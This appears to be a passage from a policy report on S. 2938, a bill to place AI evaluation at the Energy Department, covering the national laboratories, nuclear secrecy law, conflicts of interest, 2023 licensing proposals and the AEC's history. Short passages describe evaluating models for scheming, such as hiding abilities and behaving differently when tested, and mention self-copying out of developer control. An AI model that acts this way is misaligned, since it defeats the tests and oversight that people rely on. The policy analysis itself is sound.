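The sponsors did not explain why they chose Energy. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley spoke of national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal accused AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market. Neither mentioned the department's laboratories. A memo the sponsors shared with reporters put more weight on loss of control and on adversaries turning AI into weapons, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. Two years earlier, the same senators had called for an independent body to license AI.

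The bill's sponsors probably chose the Energy Department because of the kind of testing they wanted. The program would have to offer "standardized and classified" tests, use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and arrange classified assessments by independent third parties where feasible. Few civilian agencies already have cleared staff who could begin that work. Energy was also politically safer than a new agency, because Republicans could vote to use existing laboratories.

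Most objections concern the power itself and would apply equally to Commerce. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason reports. He is right about the risk of delay, but the bill gives officials no express power to say no. Reason also argues that developers would spend time and money on safety instead of on keeping the American lead. Handing over files and answering questions would cost a company with billions in revenue very little, so this objection depends almost entirely on how long Energy would take.

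The provision that drew the most alarm would direct the program to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across most tasks, work autonomously for long periods and potentially modify itself in ways that evade human control. Energy could not nationalize anything itself and would only have to set out the option for Congress. MIRI praised the provision as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. Its main complaint is that the bill does not address systems developed in other countries, which could be just as dangerous. MIRI recommends adding international agreements to the subjects of the permanent plan.

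The bill's supporters included Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed the bipartisan sponsorship in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. The supporters, too, said little about the choice of department.

### What the laboratories can do

Arguments for the Energy Department usually start with its size. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill to expand the department's AI research, the 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The National Nuclear Security Administration runs classified and unclassified computing for the nuclear stockpile, and the department already builds AI models. These findings come from sponsors who wanted to fund the laboratories. They are reasonable evidence of scale but do not show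 how many of those employees have tested a frontier model.

Most of the laboratories' staff are also not federal employees. Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, and partnerships that include the University of California run Los Alamos and Livermore. The contractors can pay scientists more than the civil service does, which helps them compete with AI companies for staff. But federal policy reserves the approval of licences for government employees, so a contractor's scientist could test a model but not license it. If Congress turned S. 2938 into a true licensing law, Energy would need officials in Washington who could understand the laboratories' findings and challenge them.

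Energy's computers are more than adequate for testing. Livermore's El Capitan, which became the world's fastest supercomputer on the standard ranking in November 2024, can do about 1.7 × 10^18 high-precision operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take almost two years, though AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which the machine does several times faster. Energy could not easily use it to train a rival to a frontier model, but running a finished model through thousands of tests takes a tiny fraction of that computation. However, scientists already use these machines for weapons simulations and other research, and S. 2938 provides no money to buy more.

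The laboratories have the clearest advantage on nuclear weapons, because a company cannot reproduce tests whose correct answers are secret. In April 2024 NNSA specialists began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret computing environment, where they could ask it about subjects that the company's own staff are not allowed to know. Axios reported on the work that November, but Anthropic and NNSA did not publicly describe what the testers had found.

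In August 2025 Anthropic published more about a second project with NNSA and the laboratories. NNSA gave the company a list of signs that separate a dangerous nuclear conversation from a harmless one, such as a student's question about reactors. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on a few hundred artificial prompts. The company reported that the classifier caught about 95% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about events in the news.

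This was a sensible way to turn secret knowledge into a public safeguard, and it suggests that NNSA can work with a developer without handing over classified material. The evidence is limited because Anthropic wrote both the prompts and the report. It also measures only whether a filter recognizes a dangerous question. A licensing agency would also need to know how much the model could help someone who got past the filter.

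The value of the nuclear expertise is also in some doubt. Building a nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely and no chatbot can supply. People trying to make a pathogen or break into a computer network may be held back mainly by a lack of skill. The laboratories may therefore be strongest in an area where AI adds relatively little danger.

The Energy Department's laboratories have a more limited record in biology. In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how much GPT-4o could help experts and novices with practical laboratory tasks, such as growing cells and inserting genetic material into them. This kind of experiment is much more informative than a written quiz because it measures what people can do. In cybersecurity, the Idaho laboratory has studied attacks on power equipment for decades. In a 2007 experiment, its engineers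 wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it commands over a network. Expertise in power plants does not necessarily extend to bank or hospital software, where the NSA and private firms have more experience.

S. 2938 would have Energy look for much more than weapons. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" covers the following subjects.

| Subject in the bill | What Energy could bring to it |
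|---|---|
| Weapons in the hands of foreign adversaries or terrorists | Unmatched on nuclear weapons, good on biology and chemistry |
| Threats to critical infrastructure | Strong on the electricity grid and industrial controls |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Little record |
| "Scheming", or deceiving the people in charge | Little record |
| Erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets | No special expertise |

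To test for deception, evaluators have to create situations in which a model would gain by hiding its abilities, then check whether it behaves differently when there are signs of a test. The bill's definitions would give evaluators little help. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, would cover a chatbot that writes 150 words when the user asked for 100. The Energy Department would first have to separate minor failures like this from real danger.

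The laboratories have one relevant tradition, which is assessing weapons they cannot fully test. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so laboratory directors rely on simulations, experiments on components and careful estimates of uncertainty to assess each year whether the weapons would work. AI evaluators face a similar problem, because nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet. The laboratories' habits are encouraging, but the comparison is limited because physicists understand warheads far better than anyone understands large neural networks, and because a model, unlike a warhead, may behave differently when it is being tested.

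Two House members have proposed a job that fits the laboratories better. The ATOMIC Act, from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would have Energy test models only for nuclear-related risks, according to *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, a report by the Utah radio station KDXU. The bill would protect trade secrets and cover only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, so the ten-person hospital company would be exempt. Even this narrow bill would have Energy look for deceptive behavior and unpredictability in high-stakes settings, so it would need some new skills under either bill.

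Commerce has already used Energy's specialists while keeping control. In November 2024, its testing center formed a task force on national security testing that included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. But such arrangements depend on Energy's willingness to cooperate, and Energy can put its own projects first when its scientists are busy.

### A 2024 bill to build the capacity

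Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) notes that S. 2938 provides no new funding. The lack of funding matters more at the laboratories than in an ordinary government office, because laboratory scientists usually have to charge their hours to a funded project. Without an appropriation, the Secretary would have to pay for the tests by cutting other work.

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had proposed to build that capacity a year earlier. Their Department of Energy AI Act would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. The $12 billion total is 240 times the $50 million that S. 5616 authorized for its office at Commerce, though most of it would have gone to research. Energy would have set up at least eight AI centers at the laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year, and hired and trained at least 500 new researchers. AGORA's *Department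 of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the proposal to 10 July 2024 and lists it as defunct.

The bill would also have created a program to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the heads of several security agencies. The listed risks included those involving classified information and nuclear weapons, as well as an AI system's ability to deceive a human operator and to act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions. The sponsors thus thought Energy should study deception and expected the research to take money and time. Energy would have had three years to develop safe AI systems and the science behind them, whereas S. 2938 would give it 90 days to start testing for the same dangers.

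Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put duties on AI companies but would not pay for researchers. It could be combined fairly easily with Manchin and Murkowski's 2024 bill, which would have paid for researchers but put no duties on companies. The 2024 bill would also have told the Energy Department to develop "best-in-class" AI models of its own and to seek partnerships with private companies, so under a combined law the department would build AI alongside the firms whose products it was testing.

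### What nuclear secrecy law reaches

The Energy Department already controls one kind of information that an AI model might produce. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Data that the government has declassified is exempt. Officials have long held that such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if whoever worked it out never had access to government files. On that view, a commercial model that derived an unpublished detail of a warhead would produce Restricted Data.

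The government has rarely tested this power against private citizens. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows such a ban.

The law would not support a general AI licence, because it applies only to nuclear subjects. A model could help design a pathogen, break into a bank or mislead its users without revealing any Restricted Data. Even for nuclear risks, the law punishes people who disclose secrets but does not require developers to let officials examine a model before release. It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as Restricted Data if the model would reveal a secret only when asked the right question.

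Energy has one power that looks more like licensing. Under section 57b of the same act, Americans need the Secretary's authorization to help foreigners produce special nuclear material, and the department's regulations apply this requirement to technical advice as well as equipment. If a model gave a foreign customer instructions for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, its developer might need an authorization. Rozenshtein's argument about Commerce, that a dangerous answer can be an export, could apply here. But the regulations exempt publicly available information, and the power again covers only nuclear matters. Without a new statute, Energy could not have done what Commerce did to Anthropic in June 2026.

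### Energy's ties to the developers

The Energy Department both studies and promotes AI. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and told the department to build a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations to support the mission, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the bill, the department would therefore test its own partners' products.

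Individual laboratories also have commercial ties to AI companies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and that summer Livermore made Claude available to its staff of about 10,000. The department chose four of its sites for private AI data centers. A laboratory director who depends on a company's model for research, or hopes to host its data center, has a reason to avoid conflict with that company.

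Commerce's conflict of interest comes from its job of promoting exports, while Energy's comes from wanting the models for its own scientists. Using the models might make Energy's officials better judges, since people who use a product every day notice its faults, and the agreements give testers access they might otherwise have to fight for. But Barkow's warning about information applies strongly here. If the laboratories learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies, they may come to share the companies' view of what is dangerous.

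Congress could put some distance between the two roles. NNSA is already partly independent. Under the law that created it, the Secretary is the only Energy official outside NNSA who can direct its employees, and must do so through NNSA's administrator. A testing program inside NNSA would be separate from the officials who run the Genesis Mission, though the Secretary would still be in charge of both. It would not solve the problem at the laboratories, since Los Alamos and Livermore both belong to NNSA. A statute would also have to forbid a laboratory from testing a developer's models while receiving money or equipment from that developer, or at least assign the testing to a different laboratory.

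S. 2938 places the program "within the Department of Energy" and contains no rules on conflicts of interest or on staff who later take jobs with developers. Its provision for independent third-party assessments might catch some favouritism, but it applies only "to the extent feasible". Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. S. 2938 would combine the two roles again for AI, in the department that inherited the commission's laboratories.

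### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March. Chemical Facility Security News said her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, but expected the industry's opposition to be an obstacle.

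The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, postponed its work on a package of AI bills in late July because senators could not reach bipartisan agreement (Buchanan, *AI Legislative Status*). In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing in a letter that swarms of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election. Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, saying that existing powers were adequate.

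The senators with the most control over the timetable were already working on a different plan. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks among Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Sen. Amy Klobuchar. Their proposal would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test the developers' products. Negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release. Reuters notes that Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department. It does not oversee the Energy Department's laboratories, so its members would lose influence if they approved Hawley and Blumenthal's choice.

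S. 2938 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, which is very unlikely. Hawley and Blumenthal both remain in the Senate and could introduce it again, with Blumenthal in the majority party. They would still face competing plans. Sen. Mark Warner, who may become chairman of the Intelligence Committee, would have NIST test AI models, according to Crowell & Moring. A new version of S. 2938 would have a better chance if its sponsors explained what Energy can do that NIST cannot, and provided the money to do it.

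## The 2023 proposals for a new regulator

In 2023, two years before they chose the Energy Department, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an independent regulator to license AI. Other senators proposed new commissions that year, and the chief executive of OpenAI asked Congress to license his company's products. Congress enacted none of these plans. The debate over them still matters because the main objection to a new licensing agency came out of it, that such an agency would protect the companies already in the lead.

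### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that held the hearing, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT the previous November; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records what they said, except for a few missing answers.

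When Sen. John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves out of the developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman told Sen. Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need such a scheme. He intended it for much more powerful models, and said he did not know when they would arrive.

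Sen. Jon Ossoff asked how a law could define the models that need a licence. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though Congress would have to let it rise or fall as methods improved. He preferred a test of what a model can do, such as change a person's beliefs or behavior, or help create a new biological agent. Most later bills used a compute threshold.

Marcus wanted a cabinet-level organization, because the risks were too numerous and the technology too fast-moving for existing agencies to handle alongside their other work. His model was the FDA. A company that wanted to reach 100 million people would first have to convince outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms, and the agency could recall the product after release.

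Montgomery preferred what IBM calls "precision regulation", which sets rules for particular uses of AI and makes them strictest for the riskiest uses. Existing agencies could apply these rules at once, and she feared that creating a new agency would delay action on present harms. Hirono pointed out that this approach is weak because the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its developer cannot register it for one use. Sen. Chris Coons added that the existing agencies lacked money and legal powers. Montgomery conceded to Sen. Lindsey Graham that some tools might need a licence, and when Sen. Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine a specialized agency eventually, she said "absolutely".

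The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham, Booker, Dick Durbin and Peter Welch as senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Hawley and Blumenthal, who ran the hearing, were more doubtful. Hawley said that agencies usually get captured by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked scientific expertise.

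### An independent body to license GPT-4

In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a new regulator. The short framework from Blumenthal's office would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants and would also track how AI affected employment.

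To address Hawley's worry about capture, the framework proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, aimed partly at people who move between the regulator and the industry. It also raised the possibility of letting state attorneys general enforce the law, so they could protect the public if the federal body became too friendly with the companies. The framework also included Hawley's preferred remedy, making companies legally accountable for harm, which Georgetown University's CSET lists as one of the framework's four other parts.

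The framework did not specify who would appoint the body's leaders, its budget, the grounds for refusing a licence or the time limit for a decision. CSET objected that Congress would have to define the key elements of AI technology before anyone could license the firms developing it. The framework's example, GPT-4, shows why a definition is needed. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the 10^26 threshold in the senators' 2025 bill would have excluded it. A licence tied to GPT-4's abilities would by now cover many models, including some that anyone can download.

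Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). None appeared that year, and the bill that followed in 2025, S. 2938, assigned the work to Energy. Neither senator appears to have explained the change publicly. Their remarks at the hearing suggest the reason may be that Blumenthal had worried about scientific expertise, which the national laboratories already have, and Hawley had never trusted agencies much. They may not have abandoned the independent body altogether, since the bill would have Energy advise Congress on whether to create a new agency.

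### Warren and Graham's licence for the largest platforms

At the hearing, Graham compared AI to nuclear power, which nobody may produce without a licence. Ten weeks later he and Sen. Elizabeth Warren introduced S. 2597, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023). It was the most detailed licensing plan of the year, but it targeted large technology companies in general, and AI was only one of the issues it covered.

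The bill would create an independent five-member commission, with no more than three members from one party. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent for five-year terms and could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. No commissioner or employee could have a financial interest in a platform company. The rule exempts securities that a commissioner's spouse receives as pay, so a commissioner married to a Google engineer could apparently keep Google shares. The section on commissioners does not limit the jobs they take after leaving.

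Congress would authorize $500 million a year for the commission, ten times what S. 5616 later authorized for the Commerce office. The commission could also spend any penalties that it did not return to consumers, without further permission from Congress. Penalties are generally capped at 15% of the parent company's annual revenue, but the cap is 50% for data breaches, or 75% if the company does not report the breach in time. For a company with $400 billion in revenue, a 15% penalty would be $60 billion, or 120 times the commission's yearly budget. Being able to spend penalties would protect the commission from budget threats but give it a financial reason to punish companies. Most staff would receive ordinary civil service pay, which would make it harder to hire the scientists Blumenthal had in mind.

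The commission would contain an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. The president would appoint its director without the Senate's consent, and the commissioners could not dismiss the director, who would have the same protection from removal as they would. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so a court might well have done the same here.

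#### Who needs the licence

A company needs a licence if it operates a "dominant platform". The definition of a platform includes digital assistants and other services that let users make queries and receive large amounts of information, so it probably covers chatbots. To count as dominant, a platform must meet one condition in each row of the table, and other businesses must depend on its owner to reach their customers or to get a tool they need.

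| | Owner is publicly traded | Owner is private |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the United States | 50 million a month, or 100,000 business users | 25 million a month, or 75,000 business users |
| Overall size | US sales or market value above $550 billion, or 1 billion monthly users worldwide | Assets or earnings above $30 billion, or 1 billion monthly users worldwide |

The commission could raise these numbers but not reduce them below the figures in the bill, as with the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act.

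OpenAI was private in July 2023 and far below the size conditions in the right-hand column. It might still have needed a licence, because the bill treats anyone with a right to at least 25% of a company's profits as controlling it, and Microsoft reportedly had a right to much more than that. A startup that trained an equally powerful model without a rich partner would not have needed one. The requirement depends on how many customers and how much money a company has, and the bill has no test of what a model can do.

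#### How a company would lose it

Under the bill, the office "shall grant" a licence to every operator of a dominant platform. The only stated ground for refusal is a finding by CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, that licensing a foreign applicant would threaten national security. An American company would therefore get its licence automatically, and the licence matters because the commission could revoke it.

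If the law were in force and the licensing office asked the commission on 1 March 2027 to revoke a company's licence, the company would have until 28 August to reply, and the commission would then have until 24 February 2028 to rule. The commission would have to consider whether the company had committed repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct that caused significant harm, and whether it had failed to deal with the causes, for example by dismissing the executives responsible. If the commission ruled against the company on the last day allowed, the licence would continue for another year, until 24 February 2029, or longer if the company sued. After that the company could not operate in the United States.

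A two-year wait may be reasonable before the government closes one of the country's largest employers, but it is too slow for a dangerous model, which would probably be out of date by then. The commission could act faster by ordering a company to stop an illegal practice or by asking a court for an injunction, but only if the practice broke the bill's rules on transparency, competition, privacy or national security. None of these rules covers a model that helps someone make a weapon.

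Senior executives would have to certify every year that their company was complying with those rules, and could go to prison for up to five years for knowingly lying. Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things* suggests that the rules on content moderation might require AI companies to tell users when they block a prompt. Such notices might help users, but they have little to do with safety.

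The bill's timetable contradicts itself. Most of the law, including the part creating the commission, would take effect a year after enactment. But the commission would have to appoint an advisory board on AI within 60 days of enactment and issue its first rules within a year, so it would come into existence on the day those rules were due and the first commissioner's one-year term ended.

Because the bill amends the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, where Graham was the senior Republican. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists no action after that. The sponsors avoided taking work away from existing agencies. The Office of Senator Warren's *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023) says that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department would enforce the new law alongside the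 commission. Sharing enforcement would reduce opposition from those agencies, but a company might face three federal enforcers that interpret the same rule differently.

### Bennet's commission and Lieu's study

Sen. Michael Bennet and Welch reintroduced their Digital Platform Commission Act two days after the hearing, having revised it to cover AI. It would create a five-member commission to write rules for digital platforms, with heavier duties for the most important ones. Welch had compared the idea to the commissions Congress created for railroads and for Wall Street. The Milken Institute, a think tank, listed licensing among the features that set Warren and Graham's bill apart from others like Bennet's. Bennet's commission could penalize a company only after catching it breaking a rule, and could not take away its right to operate. That makes the commission less threatening to businesses,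 including those that treat fines as a business expense.

In January 2023 Ted Lieu called for a dedicated AI agency, but he thought Congress did not yet know enough to design one and wanted a commission to advise on its structure first. In June he and Rep. Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, proposed a temporary commission of 20 members, with each party choosing half. It would have taken about a year to produce its main recommendations.

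The other proposals give Lieu's caution some support. The framework left out the hardest choices, and S. 2597 had a commissioner's term ending on the day the commission began. A year of study would have delayed regulation by about one generation of models. In hindsight, that delay would have mattered little, because Congress did not pass the study bill or create an agency, and the study would have finished long ago. Lieu has since become less patient, and his 2026 shutdown bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules.

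### Whether licences protect the incumbents

Durbin said at the hearing that he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Many people in the industry offered the cynical explanation that OpenAI wanted a licence because its competitors would struggle to get one.

The cost of a licence is largely fixed. If the tests, lawyers and paperwork cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a startup with $10 million in the bank could not apply. Delay also favours established companies, which can sell their old models while they wait for approval of new ones. The leading company may also influence the standard. Altman told Hawley that he wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had developed for GPT-4, which would have required rivals to copy OpenAI's procedures. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the new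 agency, Altman offered to send recommendations.

Marcus warned that a captured agency could appear to act while only keeping out "the little players". In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue that licensing and compulsory disclosure, registration and auditing can fail to fix the problems that prompted them or can damage other goals, such as competition. They also doubt the case for a single AI regulator, because it would overlap with agencies that already oversee AI in medicine, finance and other fields.

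Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen of them described companies shaping which issues politicians discuss. These opinions are not proof, but they are consistent with the outcome. Three years after the hearing, there is no federal licence for AI, and the industry has paid none of the costs a licence would impose. If companies did capture the process, they profited more from avoiding a licence than they would have from obtaining one.

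The largest companies also disagreed about licensing in 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, supported licences and a new agency. Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to have NIST guide the existing regulators, and IBM took a similar view at the hearing. Google's position suggests that licensing would not obviously benefit every big technology company. It may still have favoured OpenAI and Microsoft, which were then in the lead, because a licence is worth most to companies that already have a product on the market.

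#### Exempting smaller rivals

Altman answered the objection by telling Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others at the front, and that Congress should spare startups and open-source projects. A compute threshold separates these groups fairly well. Training with 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so a company that can afford it can probably afford to apply for a license. The company most at risk is a new challenger that has raised enough money for one large training run and has no revenue to cover its expenses while it waits for approval.

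A revenue floor would protect that challenger. The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a licensed auditor starts at $5 billion in revenue, and Anthropic's draft bill also uses financial thresholds. Incumbents would then bear a cost that their smaller rivals escape, the reverse of what critics feared. But a floor makes the law less effective against dangerous models, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. Under Warren and Graham's bill, the extreme case, a company could build almost anything before it had enough customers to need a licence.

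Congress could remove most of the burden on small companies without exempting anyone. It could charge fees in proportion to revenue, have government staff run the expensive tests, and set deadlines so that a small company knows how long its money must last. These measures need a well-funded agency, because an underfunded one would make applicants pay for the testing and wait longer, which would hurt the smallest companies most.

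None of this helps developers who publish their models' weights, because they could not obey an order to withdraw a faulty model. Such models are often the cheapest competition for OpenAI and Anthropic, so a strict licence would remove some of the two companies' rivals even if applying were free. Whether that loss of competition is justified depends on how dangerous published weights are, and companies that sell closed models are poor judges of that danger.

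### What developers have asked for since

Altman later changed his position. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Cruz asked what would happen if the United States adopted a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and Altman had always wanted to limit licensing to the most powerful systems. Still, a company that saw licences as reliable protection from rivals would be unlikely to describe prior approval that way. The change of administration is the most likely explanation. Some kind of regulation looked probable in 2023, and OpenAI could hope to shape it, but in 2025 the company could hope to avoid regulation entirely.

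Anthropic's draft bill of June 2026 would not require a licence or create a new agency, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluators instead. These approaches would cost the companies less than the system Altman described in 2023 and would let developers decide whether to release a model.

The June letter from Commerce gave developers a different reason to want a regulator. A licensing commission with published rules and deadlines would have been slower to shut down Anthropic's models and would have had to explain its decision. That protection would help large companies, but small ones need it more because they could not survive 18 days without their only product.

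## How Congress built two new regulators: nuclear safety and consumer finance

The commissions that senators proposed in 2023 never hired anyone, so two regulators that Congress did build give a better idea of how quickly a new agency might start work and how well it might resist pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened 100 days after the president signed its founding law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took almost two years to bring its first case. Congress gave the leaders of both agencies legal protection from dismissal, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not allow such protection for most regulators.

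### One agency to promote reactors and license them

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and also made the AEC responsible for both encouraging a nuclear power industry and protecting the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, Walker (2000) argues that combining these duties gradually ruined the agency's credibility on safety. Walker was the official historian of the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so he had some reason to be hard on the AEC, but he also defends its regulatory staff on many points.

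Officials feared that the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race", and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, pressed for faster reactor construction. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology before it was born.

A company needed a construction permit, which the AEC issued if it had reasonable assurance that the plant could run without undue risk, and an operating licence, which it issued once the plant was complete. Applicants could start building before they had settled every safety question, because nobody yet knew enough to write universal standards. The AEC's staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each design, and the commissioners made the final decision.

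In 1956 the AEC overruled the panel and granted a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison a permit to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The panel had reported internally that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though the accident did not harm the public.

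A dispute about emergency cooling did more damage to the AEC. By the late 1960s reactors had become so large that, if they lost their cooling water, the molten fuel might break out of the containment building. Safety then depended on emergency systems that would quickly flood the core. The AEC planned a test reactor to check whether these systems worked, but it took money from that project and other safety research to develop breeder reactors.

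In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it, let the water escape through a break and injected the emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

The experiment was a poor imitation of a real reactor, but instead of explaining this and taking the time to run better tests, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. It rushed out temporary standards in June 1971, when it was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor and utilities were demanding faster licences. News of the tests got out, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts about the standards. The AEC had to hold hearings, which took 135 days and produced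 more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made only small revisions, though Walker considers them important, so the staff's engineering judgement may have been mostly sound, but hiding the results gave people good reason to distrust the agency.

The AEC's wish to promote nuclear power also affected what it wanted authority to regulate. Nuclear plants discharge warm water that can harm fish. When members of Congress proposed letting the AEC regulate these discharges, it opposed the bills unless coal and oil plants faced the same conditions. It feared that the cost of cooling equipment would put nuclear power at a disadvantage. In July 1971 a federal appeals court said the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law. That October the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the agency to fight the industry's political battles.

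The AEC had already tried to separate its two jobs internally. In 1961 it gave the regulatory staff their own director, and in 1963 it moved them to a different site. The same commissioners still controlled both sides, and one critic compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. An AI licensing office under the Secretary of Commerce or Energy would have the same weakness.

### The split of 1974

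In 1973 the AEC itself asked for a legal separation. The Arab oil embargo then gave Nixon a different reason to want a separate agency, which he hoped would license reactors faster. Many critics of nuclear power wanted one because they hoped it would be stricter. Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act, and President Gerald Ford signed it on 11 October 1974.

The Act abolished the AEC. The NRC took over licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, weapons work and reactor research. The research agency became part of the new Energy Department in October 1977. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a file of memos prepared for Ford's signature, estimated that the research agency would have about $4.2 billion and 7,124 employees in its first year, and the NRC about $140 million and 1,900 employees. The NRC would have five members.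 It would also have its own research office, so it would not have to rely entirely on scientists at the agency promoting reactors.

Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975, 100 days after Ford signed the Act, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC could open so quickly because it had very little to create. The Act transferred all the AEC's licensing and related regulatory functions to it, including the panel that heard licensing cases (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Subpart A*). The AEC's regulatory staff had been writing rules and reviewing reactor designs for 20 years, and the NRC carried on that work.

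An AI regulator would have no equivalent staff to take over. The NRC's first budget was more than $800 million in today's dollars, about 80 times CAISI's budget. Congress could move CAISI's testers, some of BIS's licensing officers and a few NNSA specialists into a new agency within months, but they would bring no rules on which models to approve.

### Too close to the industry, then too slow

The NRC inherited the AEC's staff and habits. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The plant released very little radiation.

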